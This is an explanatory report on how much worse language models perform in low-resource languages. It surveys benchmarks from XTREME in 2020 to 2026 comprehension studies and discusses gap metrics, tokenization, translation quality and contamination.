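# How much worse language models perform in low-resource languages

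## How the gap is measured, and what XTREME found in 2020

Language models learn to predict text from very large collections, mostly from the web, where English is far more common than any other language. A model that does a task well in English usually does it less well in Swahili, Burmese or Quechua, and the difference between the two scores is the language gap. Researchers measure the gap with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers, in as many languages as they can get. XTREME, released in 2020, was an early attempt to do this across dozens of languages and several kinds of task. Any figure for the gap depends on the model, which languages count as low-resource, where the test items came from and how researchers compare the scores.

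### Which languages are low-resource

A language is low-resource when it has little digital text or little labelled data, which is text that people have marked up with the correct answers for a task. The number of speakers has little to do with it. Bengali has about nine times as many speakers as Dutch (272 million against 30 million), but less than a twentieth of Dutch's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily to train language models. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) lists these figures for 37 languages. Their shares of the archive range from 45.9% for English to 0.0025% for Assamese, with Burmese at 0.013%.

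Researchers who classify languages by their share of web text use different cut-offs. Bengali, at 0.093%, is low-resource by Lai and colleagues' cut-offs but medium-resource by those in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (2023), by Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages it includes.

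In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) measured a language's raw text by its number of Wikipedia pages, and its labelled data by its number of entries in two large catalogues of language datasets. The languages fell into six clusters.

| Class | What exists | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no text | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
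| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Very much text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages. Bengali is in class 3. The scheme is coarse because Joshi and colleagues counted datasets, not their contents, so a small dataset counts as much as a huge one.

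### Tokens and fertility

Scarce text in a language also causes problems before the model itself processes the input. A tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary that developers build from the most frequent character sequences in their training text. The tokenizer keeps common English words whole but breaks words from languages that were rare in that text into many short pieces, down to single bytes where the vocabulary barely covers the script.

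The usual measure of this splitting is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Its minimum is 1, when every word in the text has its own entry in the vocabulary. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) divides each language's fertility by that of English, using the same sentences in every language so that differences in subject matter don't affect the result. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, the median for African languages is 1.88 times the English figure, and Amharic, which has its own script, reaches 7.4 times. Providers charge by the token and limit how many tokens a model can process at once, so the same conversation costs more in Amharic and reaches the limit sooner.

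Tokens per word is a poor measure for some languages. A language such as Kinyarwanda packs into one word what English spreads over several, so it has more tokens per word but fewer words, and the ratio exaggerates its token burden. In scripts that put no spaces between words, there is no obvious way to count the words. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), whose languages include Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese, uses tokens per character for that reason.

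It is harder to establish whether high fertility itself lowers scores. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject, and the relation was statistically significant in 24. But the languages with high fertility are mostly the ones with little training text, so this correlation can't be used to separate the two causes. In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020), Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues separated them by training new single-language models on the same data with different tokenizers. They concluded that a tokenizer built for the language matters about as much as the amount of training data. Their nine languages, including Finnish and Turkish, all had much more text available than Yoruba, so the result may not hold for the languages whose words are split into the most tokens.

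### Translated tests, native tests and translate-test

A translated benchmark puts the same English items into every language. A native benchmark uses items that people wrote, or text that they annotated, in the target language. Translation holds the content constant, which makes scores comparable, but translated prose is less varied than natural prose, bad translations lower the model's score, and the topics are those that interested the English writers. Native items are closer to what speakers of the language would ask, but the English and Indonesian sets, for example, may differ in difficulty, in which case the gap reflects differences between the tests as well as the model's ability in each language.

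Translate-test is a way of running a model in which a machine translation system translates each item from the target language into English, and the model answers the English version. If the model does better this way than with the original text, users of the language get better results by translating into English first, and the model's weakness is more in the language than in the task.

### Points, margins above chance and errors

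Most papers state the gap in points, as the English score minus the other language's score. This is easy to read but misleading at both ends of the scale. Near the bottom, guessing raises the weaker score. On a four-option test, a model that understands nothing of language X still gets about 25% right. To correct for this, one can subtract that chance level from both scores, then divide the result for X by the result for English. Near the top, the gap in points has to shrink because both scores are approaching 100%. The ratio of errors, which is the percentage wrong in X divided by the percentage wrong in English, does not have that problem.

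In an invented example, an old model scores 90% in English and 75% in language X on a four-option test, and a new model scores 96% in English and 90% in language X.

The gap between English and X falls from 15 points to 6. Measured above chance, the old model scores 50 points in X and 65 in English, or 77% as many, and the new one scores 65 and 71, or 92% as many. But the old model gets 25% of answers wrong in X and 10% in English, and the new one gets 10% and 4% wrong, so with both models a speaker of X meets 2.5 times as many errors as a speaker of English.

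Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the model has become useful in X should look at the 90%. A hospital that wants to know whether its X-speaking patients get the same service as its English-speaking ones should look at the ratio of 2.5. But the ratio becomes unstable when English errors are rare. If the model gets 1% of the English questions wrong, a handful of faulty questions can double or halve the ratio.

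### XTREME: the design

Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020), in *XTREME*, put together nine tasks in 40 languages, which belong to 12 families plus two languages with no known relatives. The tasks form four groups:

- Classification: XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and PAWS-X, where it decides whether two sentences are paraphrases.
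- Structured prediction: labelling words by part of speech, and picking out the names of people, places and organisations.
- Question answering: XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP, where the model marks the stretch of a passage that answers a question.
- Sentence retrieval: BUCC and Tatoeba, where it finds a sentence's translation among many candidates.

XTREME's tasks cover its languages unevenly. Only the name-finding task includes all 40, while XNLI includes 15 and PAWS-X seven. Yoruba appears only in the two word-labelling tasks. Hu and colleagues chose the languages from the 100 largest Wikipedias, which excludes the 2,191 languages of class 0, so the benchmark measures gaps only for the world's better-resourced languages.

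Google's mBERT had learned by filling in blanked-out words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Facebook's XLM-R had learned the same way from more than ten times as much text, taken from the web in 100 languages. The models of 2020 could not simply follow an instruction, so they needed fine-tuning, a further round of training on solved examples, to do a task. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned them on English examples only (392,702 of them for XNLI) and then tested them in the other languages, except in retrieval, where they used the models without fine-tuning. In this set-up, called cross-lingual transfer, the model has to apply what it learned about the task in English to another language, such as Swahili. Hu and colleagues call the set-up zero-shot because the model gets no solved examples in the target language.

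### What XTREME found

Each gap in the table is the English score minus the average score of the other languages, in points. For question answering, the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer.

| | mBERT | XLM-R | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 16.5 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| PAWS-X | 14.1 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| XQuAD | 25.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| MLQA | 27.5 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
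| TyDiQA-GoldP | 22.2 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| **Average of these five** | **21.1** | **14.3** | **12.9** |
| Part of speech | 25.5 | 24.3 | – |
| Names | 23.6 | 19.8 | – |

More text and a larger model cut the average gap in classification and question answering by about a third. Translate-test, using Google's in-house translation system and an English-only model called BERT-large, reduced it slightly more. On XNLI, translate-test had a smaller gap than XLM-R but also lower accuracy (76.8% against 79.2%), partly because BERT-large was weaker in English. On TyDiQA-GoldP, translate-test scored higher, with 72.1 against 65.1 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. That comparison is slightly inexact because Hu and colleagues had to discard a few questions after translation.

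The XNLI results show the same pattern as the invented example above. mBERT was wrong on 19.2% of the English items and 35.7% of the items in the average other language, while XLM-R was wrong on 11.3% and about 21.5%. The gap in percentage points shrank by more than a third, but the ratio of error rates rose slightly, from 1.86 to 1.90. For Swahili, the gap fell from 31.1 points to 17.5, but the ratio hardly moved, from 2.6 to 2.5. XLM-R was much better than mBERT in Swahili, but it was also better in English by about the same proportion.

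The gap in part-of-speech tagging barely narrowed even in points, from 25.5 to 24.3. Word order seems to be one reason. Hu and colleagues found that, in the other languages, mBERT correctly labelled 50.6% of three-tag sequences that had occurred in the English training data, but 12.1% of those that had not. The model had learned English sentence patterns along with the task. This is a failure of transfer, and the model could do better in those languages when trained on them directly. With 1,000 solved examples in the target language, mBERT's average rose from 71.5 to 87.6.

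mBERT generally scored higher in languages with more Wikipedia articles. The correlation between the two was about 0.8 on most tasks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, but only about 0.35 on part-of-speech tagging and name-finding. Some of the high correlations are based on very few languages. The highest, 0.95, is for BUCC, which pairs English with only four others. For XLM-R, which did not train on Wikipedia alone, the correlations were lower, down to 0.14 on TyDiQA-GoldP. Languages with large Wikipedias also tend to be European ones that resemble English, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text.

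The Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili and Yoruba, was among the weakest. In the Tatoeba task, mBERT found the right translation for 11.5% of Swahili sentences, against 77.2% of German ones. XLM-R scored 33.6 on finding names in Yoruba, against 84.7 in English. The older mBERT scored 44.9 in Yoruba. But the benchmark includes only these two languages from the family. Scarcity also cannot explain every low score, because XLM-R scored only 23.2 on names in Japanese, a class 5 language. Hu and colleagues suspect that tokenization, and too few Chinese and Japanese characters in the shared vocabulary, explain some of the poor results in East Asian languages.

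### How far to trust the figures

Hu and colleagues advised readers to take the gaps "with a grain of salt". For part-of-speech tagging, name-finding, MLQA and TyDiQA-GoldP, the test sets differ between languages, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Two of those four tasks count toward the headline average. On TyDiQA-GoldP, for example, XLM-R scored 77.4 in Indonesian and 71.5 in English, even though the solved examples it was trained on were all in English. Hu and colleagues guessed that the Indonesian Wikipedia passages were simpler.

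XTREME also used machine translation to put the English XNLI and XQuAD items into languages that lacked a human version, so that more languages could be compared on the same content. Where professional translations existed, XTREME compared mBERT's scores on the two versions. On average, the machine-translated XQuAD understated mBERT's score by 3.0 points of F1, and the machine-translated XNLI overstated it by 2.4 points. The error can be larger for a single language. In Urdu, mBERT scored 64.5% on the machine-translated XNLI and 57.2% on the human translation, a difference of more than 7 points on a test where the average gap was 16.5. Machine-translated tests are therefore accurate enough to rank languages roughly, but not to show that one low-resource language is 3 points behind another.

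### XTREME-R

*XTREME-R* (Ruder, Constant and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the results that research groups had submitted to XTREME by April 2021. The average score across the benchmark's nine tasks had risen from 55.8 to 81.4, but much of the rise came from sentence retrieval, which had gone from 47.7 to 92.7 as developers began to train on pairs of translated sentences. Question answering and structured prediction had improved only slightly, so the average made progress look broader than it was.

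XTREME-R therefore dropped PAWS-X and BUCC, which left little room for improvement and covered few languages, and added three harder tasks. XCOPA tests everyday reasoning about causes, and the other two require the model to retrieve an answer or a description from a pool that mixes many languages. The new version has ten tasks and covers 50 languages, including new ones such as Cusco Quechua, Wolof and Haitian Creole.

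To learn more than an average score could show, Ruder and colleagues also had translators turn templates for simple reading questions into 50 languages. In one example, the model reads that Ben is smaller than Frank and must answer who is less small. XLM-R, fine-tuned on English question answering, got 23.7% of these questions wrong in English, 83.0% in Swahili, 97.1% in Quechua, 99.9% in Yoruba and 100% in Wolof. It also got 82.2% wrong in Chinese, so here too a low score does not by itself show that data is scarce.

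They pointed out that part of the gap comes from fine-tuning in English, which favours English. Models that get training examples in each language perform more evenly. XTREME-R kept English-only fine-tuning anyway, because Ruder and colleagues thought it was the best way to see how much a model has already learned about other languages before it is trained on the task in them.

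## ChatGPT and GPT-4 tested beyond English, 2023

### From fine-tuning to prompting

The models in XTREME needed fine-tuning for most tasks, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could do many tasks from written instructions. Researchers tested it by prompting, which means describing the task in words and adding the test item. If the prompt also includes a handful of solved examples, the test is few-shot. The meaning of "zero-shot" shifted slightly, because XTREME's zero-shot tests allowed fine-tuning on English examples, while ChatGPT gets no examples in any language in a zero-shot test.

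Prompting also brought new ways to get a low score. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, which has to output one of its labels, a chatbot can write a paragraph, answer in the wrong language or decline to answer. A scoring program that looks for a label may count all of these as errors. The tester also has to choose whether to write the instructions in the language of the test item or in another language.

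### The first trials of ChatGPT

Bang and colleagues asked the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT to judge the sentiment of short texts. It was right for 84% of the texts in English, 80% in Indonesian, 78% in Javanese and 56% in Buginese, a language of Indonesia with almost no web text. The best fine-tuned model also did worse in Buginese than in English. Its F1 score fell from 92.6 to 70.0, and ChatGPT's fell from 83.2 to 55.8.

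ChatGPT never recognised Javanese when asked which language a text was in, although it judged sentiment in Javanese almost as well as in English.

For translation, they took 30 sentences per language and had a native speaker mark each result as correct or not.

| Language | Correct into English (of 30) | Correct out of English (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 29 | 25 |
| Indonesian | 28 | 19 |
| Chinese | 24 | 14 |
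| Korean | 22 | 12 |
| Sundanese | 9 | 0 |
| Javanese | 7 | 6 |

ChatGPT did worse in every other language tested than in English, and it sometimes wrote in a related language instead of the one requested. Bang and colleagues concluded that it was weaker at producing these languages than at understanding them.

Thirty sentences are enough to show a large difference but not a small one. A score of 9 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 48% (a 95% confidence range), and 0 out of 30 with any rate up to about 11%. The true rate for French, which scored 29 out of 30, is almost certainly above 80%. ChatGPT was therefore much worse at Sundanese than at French, but the test is too small to show whether it understood Sundanese better than Javanese. The sentiment test is also too small to show slight differences. Lai and colleagues pointed out that it used at most 50 texts per language,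 so the six-point gap between English and Javanese amounts to three texts at most.

### Seven tasks and 37 languages

Lai and colleagues used far larger test sets. Between 1 March and 5 April 2023, they tested ChatGPT zero-shot on seven tasks in 37 languages. They ran each task twice in every language other than English, once with English instructions and once with instructions they had machine-translated into that language.

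One task was XNLI, the XTREME test of whether one sentence follows from another. It has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%. The table compares ChatGPT with mT5-XXL, a Google model fine-tuned on XNLI's English training examples and their translations.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl | ChatGPT, English instructions | ChatGPT, own-language instructions | mT5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
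| English | 45.9% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 92.4% |
| French | 4.7% | 64.8% | 42.2% | 88.7% |
| Thai | 0.41% | 44.7% | 11.5% | 84.5% |
| Hindi | 0.16% | 48.8% | 5.6% | 85.3% |
| Urdu | 0.027% | 43.7% | 6.3% | 82.9% |
| Swahili | 0.008% | 50.3% | 40.8% | 83.4% |

With English instructions, ChatGPT scored 10 points above chance in Urdu and 37 points above chance in English. mT5-XXL scored nearly 40 points higher than ChatGPT in Urdu, so the Urdu items were not too hard or too badly translated for a model to answer. The amount of web text in each language doesn't explain the ranking well, since ChatGPT scored lower in Thai than in Swahili even though Thai's share of Common Crawl is about 50 times as large.

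The 6.3% score for Urdu with Urdu instructions is so far below chance that it suggests most replies were not in a form the scoring program could match to an answer. Hindi and Thai also scored far below chance, and Gujarati scored 15.2% on a four-option test even with English instructions. The set-up did not work in those languages, so these scores are poor evidence of how much ChatGPT understood.

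On most tasks, ChatGPT did better with English instructions. The main exception was a five-option test of everyday reasoning, where instructions in the language of the test raised the French score from 50.5% to 61.7% and the Swahili score from 35.6% to 46.6%, though the Urdu score fell from 34.7% to 24.5%. The advantage of English persisted after ChatGPT's first versions. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) found average scores of 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones, but noted that translation itself may have caused some of the loss.

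On some tasks, ChatGPT scored higher in other languages than in English. In part-of-speech tagging, it labelled 88.5% of words correctly in English, 93.2% in French and 92.2% in Spanish, and it beat a fine-tuned XLM-R in 13 of 17 languages. Lai and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT was good at grammar and weaker at meaning. In relation extraction, where the model picks the relation between two things mentioned in a text, such as a person and a birthplace, ChatGPT had an F1 of 61.9 in English and 84.9 in Arabic. Lai and colleagues suspected that the English test set, more than four times as large as any other, was also more varied and harder. These results are weak evidence about low-resource languages, because the tagging test included only one, Urdu, and the relation test included none.

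In some languages, ChatGPT often returned nothing. When Lai and colleagues asked it to summarize news articles, it replied to 99% of the English requests but only 43% of the Burmese and 42% of the Bengali. They did not establish why, but articles in these scripts take up many tokens, so some may have exceeded the length limit.

### GPT-4 on a translated MMLU

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, while Lai and colleagues were still collecting answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a test in 26 languages besides English. The company used Microsoft's machine translation service, Azure Translate, to translate MMLU, an English test of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The test has 14,000 questions, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, so the random error in each score is below one point.

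OpenAI included three solved examples in each prompt instead of MMLU's usual five, because some languages needed many more tokens. The letters A to D and the word "Answer" stayed in English, and OpenAI took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The model therefore could not lose points by replying in the wrong format, as ChatGPT probably had in Urdu.

GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English. The best earlier model on OpenAI's chart, GPT-3.5, had scored 70.1% in English, and GPT-4 beat that figure in 24 of the 26 other languages. The table lists scores for the three low-resource languages that OpenAI singled out, followed by the seven lowest scores on the chart. The last two columns apply the previous section's two corrections to these scores.

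| Language | Score | Margin above chance, relative to English | Errors per English error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.5% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Latvian | 80.9% | 92% | 1.3 |
| Swahili | 78.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Welsh | 77.5% | 87% | 1.6 |
| Bengali | 73.2% | 80% | 1.8 |
| Urdu | 72.6% | 79% | 1.9 |
| Nepali | 72.2% | 78% | 1.9 |
| Thai | 71.8% | 77% | 1.9 |
| Punjabi | 71.4% | 77% | 2.0 |
| Marathi | 66.7% | 69% | 2.3 |
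| Telugu | 62.0% | 61% | 2.6 |

The chart shows large progress, since someone asking the new model a question in Welsh, which has about 600,000 speakers, got better answers than someone asking the previous model in English. It also shows a wide gap between languages within the new model, with a Telugu speaker getting 2.6 times as many wrong answers as an English speaker. The chart has no scores for the older models outside English, so it can't show whether this gap had narrowed.

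The English score that GPT-4 was compared with was also fairly low. OpenAI's own report lists 75.2% for Flan-PaLM, a Google model with additional training on instructions, and GPT-4 scored below that in the seven lowest-scoring languages on the chart.

None of the seven lowest-scoring languages uses the Latin alphabet, while Latvian, Swahili and Welsh all do. Telugu has 95 million speakers and, by Lai and colleagues' figures, more than twice Swahili's share of Common Crawl, yet it scored 16.5 points lower. Part of that difference may come from the translations. OpenAI warned that they were imperfect and sometimes lost subtle information, which would lower scores, and that some kept proper names in English, which might raise them. Azure may also translate less well into Telugu than into Swahili. Without human translations to compare, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from Azure's errors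 and how much from GPT-4's.

### GPT-4 against a fine-tuned model

In *MEGA*, Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 16 datasets in 70 languages. They reused many of the XTREME tasks so that the new models could be compared with the fine-tuned ones on the same items. Their few-shot prompts included eight solved examples for most tasks and four for those with long passages. They noted that the available tests had very little coverage of African languages and the Indigenous languages of the Americas.

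The strongest fine-tuned model was Microsoft's TULRv6, which was trained on English examples of each task. Each figure is an average over the languages in the test.

| Task | GPT-4 | TULRv6 |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 73.0 | 93.2 |
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| XQuAD (F1) | 68.3 | 86.0 |
| TyDiQA-GoldP (F1) | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| Part of speech | 66.6 | 83.0 |
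| Names | 55.5 | 84.7 |

GPT-4 won only on XCOPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event from two options. But a model can have a low average without a large gap between languages. On PAWS-X, GPT-4 scored only 76.2% in English, less than 4 points above its average in the other languages. TULRv6 scored 97.2% in English and had a slightly larger gap. GPT-4 did worse than TULRv6 on this task in every language, probably because it had seen eight examples of the task and TULRv6 had seen thousands.

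On XNLI, GPT-4 scored 84.9% in English and averaged 74.7% in the other 14 languages, a gap of 10.2 points, compared with 4.8 points for TULRv6. XLM-R's gap on the same test in 2020 was also 10.2 points.

Some of GPT-4's gap may come from the prompts. Ahuja and colleagues chose the wording that worked best on English data and used it for every language. When they chose it separately for Haitian Creole on XCOPA, GPT-3.5's score rose from 72% to 75.6%, but doing the same for Tamil lowered its score slightly. When the solved examples in the prompt were in English, GPT-3.5 often answered Quechua and Haitian Creole items by apologising that the text was "not in a language that I understand", but it almost never did so when the examples were in the language being tested.

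### Translating into English first

Ahuja and colleagues also tried translate-test, using Microsoft's Bing Translator. It made little difference in high-resource languages. In Burmese, Tamil and Telugu, it raised GPT-3.5's scores by more than 30% of their original value, averaged over tasks.

They ran GPT-4 this way on only two datasets. In one, XStoryCloze, the model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. GPT-4 chose correctly for 77.6% of the stories in Burmese and 93.2% of the same stories translated into English. Translating first cut its errors by more than two-thirds, which shows that GPT-4 could do the task and that its weakness was in Burmese.

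That result may overstate how well translate-test works. Translators had produced the Burmese stories from English, so the machine was turning them back into something close to the original text. A story originally written in Burmese might lose more in translation.

On XCOPA, translation raised GPT-4's score in Tamil from 79.6% to 91.4% but lowered it in Swahili from 94.4% to 83.4%. In Quechua the score rose from 58.6% to 85.8%, but this figure is hard to trust because GPT-3.5 scored exactly 50.0%, chance level, on the translated Quechua items. For weaker models, much of the gap with English remained after translation. On XNLI, it raised GPT-3.5's Urdu score from 49.1% to 54.0%, compared with 76.2% in English.

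### Fertility and training data

OpenAI's tokenizer split Tamil and Malayalam words into about ten tokens each, so it worked almost byte by byte. Across languages, GPT-3.5's scores fell as the average number of tokens per word rose. Ahuja and colleagues found a strong and statistically significant correlation in six of the 13 tasks they examined, from −0.75 on XStoryCloze to −0.98 on XCOPA.

Ahuja and colleagues also compared scores with the amount of training text in each language. OpenAI had not published that breakdown for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they used the published figures for the older GPT-3. *Beyond English* (2025), a later study of prompt translation, lists English at 92.64% of GPT-3's tokens and Telugu at 0.00084%. For GPT-4, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) quotes only OpenAI's statement that most of the training data is English.

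The amount of text correlated strongly and positively with GPT-3.5's scores in four tasks, with a coefficient of 0.89 on XNLI. This effect is again hard to separate from that of fertility, but French and Japanese make a useful comparison because they have similar fertility with this tokenizer. On PAWS-X, GPT-3.5 scored 72.1% in French and 67.2% in Japanese. GPT-3 had trained on about 3.5 billion French tokens and 214 million Japanese ones, so the amount of text may explain part of that difference.

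Neither tokenizer fertility nor the amount of text in a language predicted scores on every task. Both correlations were weak for part-of-speech tagging. On TyDiQA-GoldP, GPT-3.5 tended to do better in languages with higher fertility and less text, but neither correlation was statistically significant. The test sets in TyDiQA-GoldP differ between languages, which may hide any real effect.

### Contamination

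A model that saw the test items during training can score well from memory. The models tested on XTREME had also trained on Wikipedia and web text, but the problem became more serious with GPT-4 because it trained on far more of the internet and OpenAI did not disclose which parts. Ahuja and colleagues looked for indirect signs that GPT-4 had seen the test items. They asked it to fill in a description of each dataset, including its languages and format, and checked whether the test items were readable online and whether the dataset was older than September 2021, when most of GPT-4's training data ends.

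GPT-4 correctly described eight of the 15 datasets, including XNLI, PAWS-X and XQuAD, and got four others partly right. Ahuja and colleagues concluded that most of the tests had probably leaked into its training data. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a model could learn what XNLI is from the many papers that describe it without seeing the answers.

They also argued that the true gap might be larger than the measured one, because contamination inflates scores and GPT-4 still did badly in low-resource languages. But contamination would hide part of the gap only if it raised scores more in those languages than in English. It could have done so, because a model that already answers most English items correctly has less to gain from having seen them. The opposite is also possible, because the English originals of many tests have more copies online than the translations. If GPT-4 had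 memorised mainly the originals, its English scores would be too high and the measured gap too wide. Their check did not compare contamination between languages, so it can't show which happened.

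## The gap on newer tests, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, OpenAI reported GPT-4's results on a machine-translated MMLU, but it was unclear how much of each gap came from the model and how much from bad translations. Researchers have since checked this for Spanish and built tests with better translations, harder questions and tasks other than multiple choice. The gaps they report range from zero to more than 40 points, depending on the language, task and model.

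### Mistranslated questions

*Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (Plaza, Melero and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 1,194 MMLU questions in English and in two Spanish translations, one by Azure Translator, the service OpenAI had used, and one by ChatGPT running GPT-4. The questions came from three categories: philosophy, US foreign policy and "miscellaneous". Two experts reviewed every question that GPT-4 got right in English but wrong in Spanish. Those with faulty translations were retranslated by hand, and GPT-4 answered them again.

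| | English | Spanish (Azure) | Spanish (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, of 1,194 | 93 | 141 | 134 |
| Right in English but wrong in Spanish | – | 69 | 57 |
| Of those, faulty translations | – | 59 | 25 |
| Of those, right after correction | – | 34 | 16 |

With Azure's translations, GPT-4 made 48 more errors in Spanish than in English, a gap of 4.0 points. With the corrections, it got 34 more answers right, which would reduce the gap to 1.2 points. With ChatGPT's translations, the gap would fall from 3.4 points to 2.1. The corrected gaps are probably a little too small, because GPT-4 retried only the questions it had failed in Spanish, so chance could only add correct answers.

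In one question, Azure translated the painter John Constable's name as "Juan Alguacil" (an *alguacil* is a kind of constable) but left the other three painters' names unchanged, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds. Mistranslated names are easy to fix. It is harder to fix a question about the phrase "American multiplication table", which once referred to the rapid growth of the US population, because Spanish has no equivalent. GPT-4 got that question wrong in both translations.

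Spanish is one of the languages that translation systems handle best. For languages with less text, Plaza and colleagues expect more errors in translation and more by the model itself, so translation could account for a larger or smaller share of the gap than in Spanish. The Spanish result therefore can't be used to adjust GPT-4's low Telugu score for translation errors.

### Questions about another country

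A perfect translation of the multiplication-table question would still be about American history. MMLU takes many of its questions from exams written in English, and a Yoruba version of its US foreign policy section tests whether a model can recall American facts in Yoruba, not whether it knows anything about Nigeria.

Cohere's *Global MMLU* has human-verified questions in 42 languages. It separates questions that depend on cultural knowledge from those that do not, so testers can score a model on each set. This separation matters more for judging a model's usefulness than for measuring its language gap, since the English and Yoruba versions cover the same American facts. But it can affect comparisons between models, because a model that is good at questions about US institutions benefits from them in every language.

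Global-MMLU mixes translations from professionals, volunteers and Google Translate. Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *MMLU-ProX* that the resulting differences in quality are hard to measure, so a low score in one language may partly reflect how the questions were translated.

Native benchmarks avoid translation errors, but their scores are harder to compare between languages. One example is INCLUDE, a set of exam-style questions about regional knowledge. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) points out that INCLUDE tests German with questions about driving licences and French with questions on other topics.

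### Harder questions: MMLU-ProX

MMLU-ProX (Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to MMLU in 29 languages, including English. Every version has the same 11,829 questions, with up to ten options each, so random guessing would get about 10% right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions, criticised its own translations and revised them, and an OpenAI model then checked the revised translations. Professional translators rated samples in 15 languages.

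The table shows the scores of three of the strongest models in the study, as of May 2025. "Thinking" means that Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning at length before answering.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| French | 75.7% | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| Nepali | 74.2% | 78.9% | 78.1% |
| Telugu | 65.9% | 71.9% | 77.9% |
| Swahili | 71.9% | 75.0% | 70.8% |
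| Zulu | 65.0% | 67.3% | 46.4% |
| Yoruba | 53.4% | 57.0% | 49.3% |
| Wolof | 43.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |

Xuan and colleagues report gaps of "up to 24.3%", which matches the difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores in French and Yoruba, but their results include much larger gaps. GPT-4.1 scored 36.6 points lower in Wolof than in English, getting 2.8 times as many questions wrong, and Qwen3 scored 43.8 points lower.

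DeepSeek-R1's Nepali score was within a point of its English score, although Xuan and colleagues rank Nepali as the lowest-resource language in the test. Their ranking follows the classes that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020, which may no longer match the data developers train on. Models may also transfer much of what they learn from Hindi to Nepali, which is closely related and uses the same script, while Wolof has no close relative with so many resources.

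Translation quality may still explain part of the gap. The translators rated accuracy on a five-point scale, and the average rating for each language ranged from 4.06 for Yoruba to 4.90 for Korean. The three lowest averages were for Yoruba, Wolof and Zulu, which are also the languages in which the models did worst.

The weaker models' scores are harder to interpret. InternLM3-8B, a small Chinese model, scored 0.6% in Wolof and 0.0% in Czech. Most of its answers were probably in a form the scoring program could not read, as with ChatGPT's 6.3% in Urdu. A similar problem may have affected GPT-4o's scores, which were 59.9% in English, 68.6% in Spanish and 45.8% in Japanese.

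### Reading: the comprehension gap

A multiple-choice test of knowledge can't show whether a model failed to understand the question or did not know the answer. To isolate understanding, da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave models the information they needed and changed only the language of the text. They used 150 articles published by Jehovah's Witnesses, whose human translators cover many languages that other publishers ignore. The procedure has four steps:

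1. A model reads an article in one of 18 languages and answers questions about it. The questions and the answers are always in English.
2. A program gives each answer an F1 score, here from 0 to 1, for its word overlap with an English reference answer.
3. The gap for a language is the average score after reading in English minus the average score after reading in that language.
4. Subtracting the gap for Portuguese, a language with plenty of text, gives the net gap.

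The main results cover questions that require the model to draw inferences, combine paragraphs or identify an article's purpose. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Their average score was 0.456 after reading in English and 0.395 after reading in Portuguese, a gap of 0.061. The average gap for the 16 remaining languages was 0.077, only 0.016 larger than the gap for Portuguese (95% confidence range 0.013 to 0.020).

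The loss in Portuguese, which has some 250 million speakers, is therefore about four-fifths of the average loss. Taken at face value, this means most of the disadvantage comes from a text not being in English, and little from the language being low-resource.

But the scoring method may have inflated the Portuguese gap. The articles and reference answers were originally in English, so a model that reads the English article can copy its words, while a model that reads the Portuguese one has to choose its own English words, and its F1 score drops if it picks a synonym. The results by question type fit this explanation. The gap was 0.242 on questions about a detail stated in the text and only 0.024 on yes-or-no questions, where wording cannot matter, though the two types use different scores and so are not strictly comparable.

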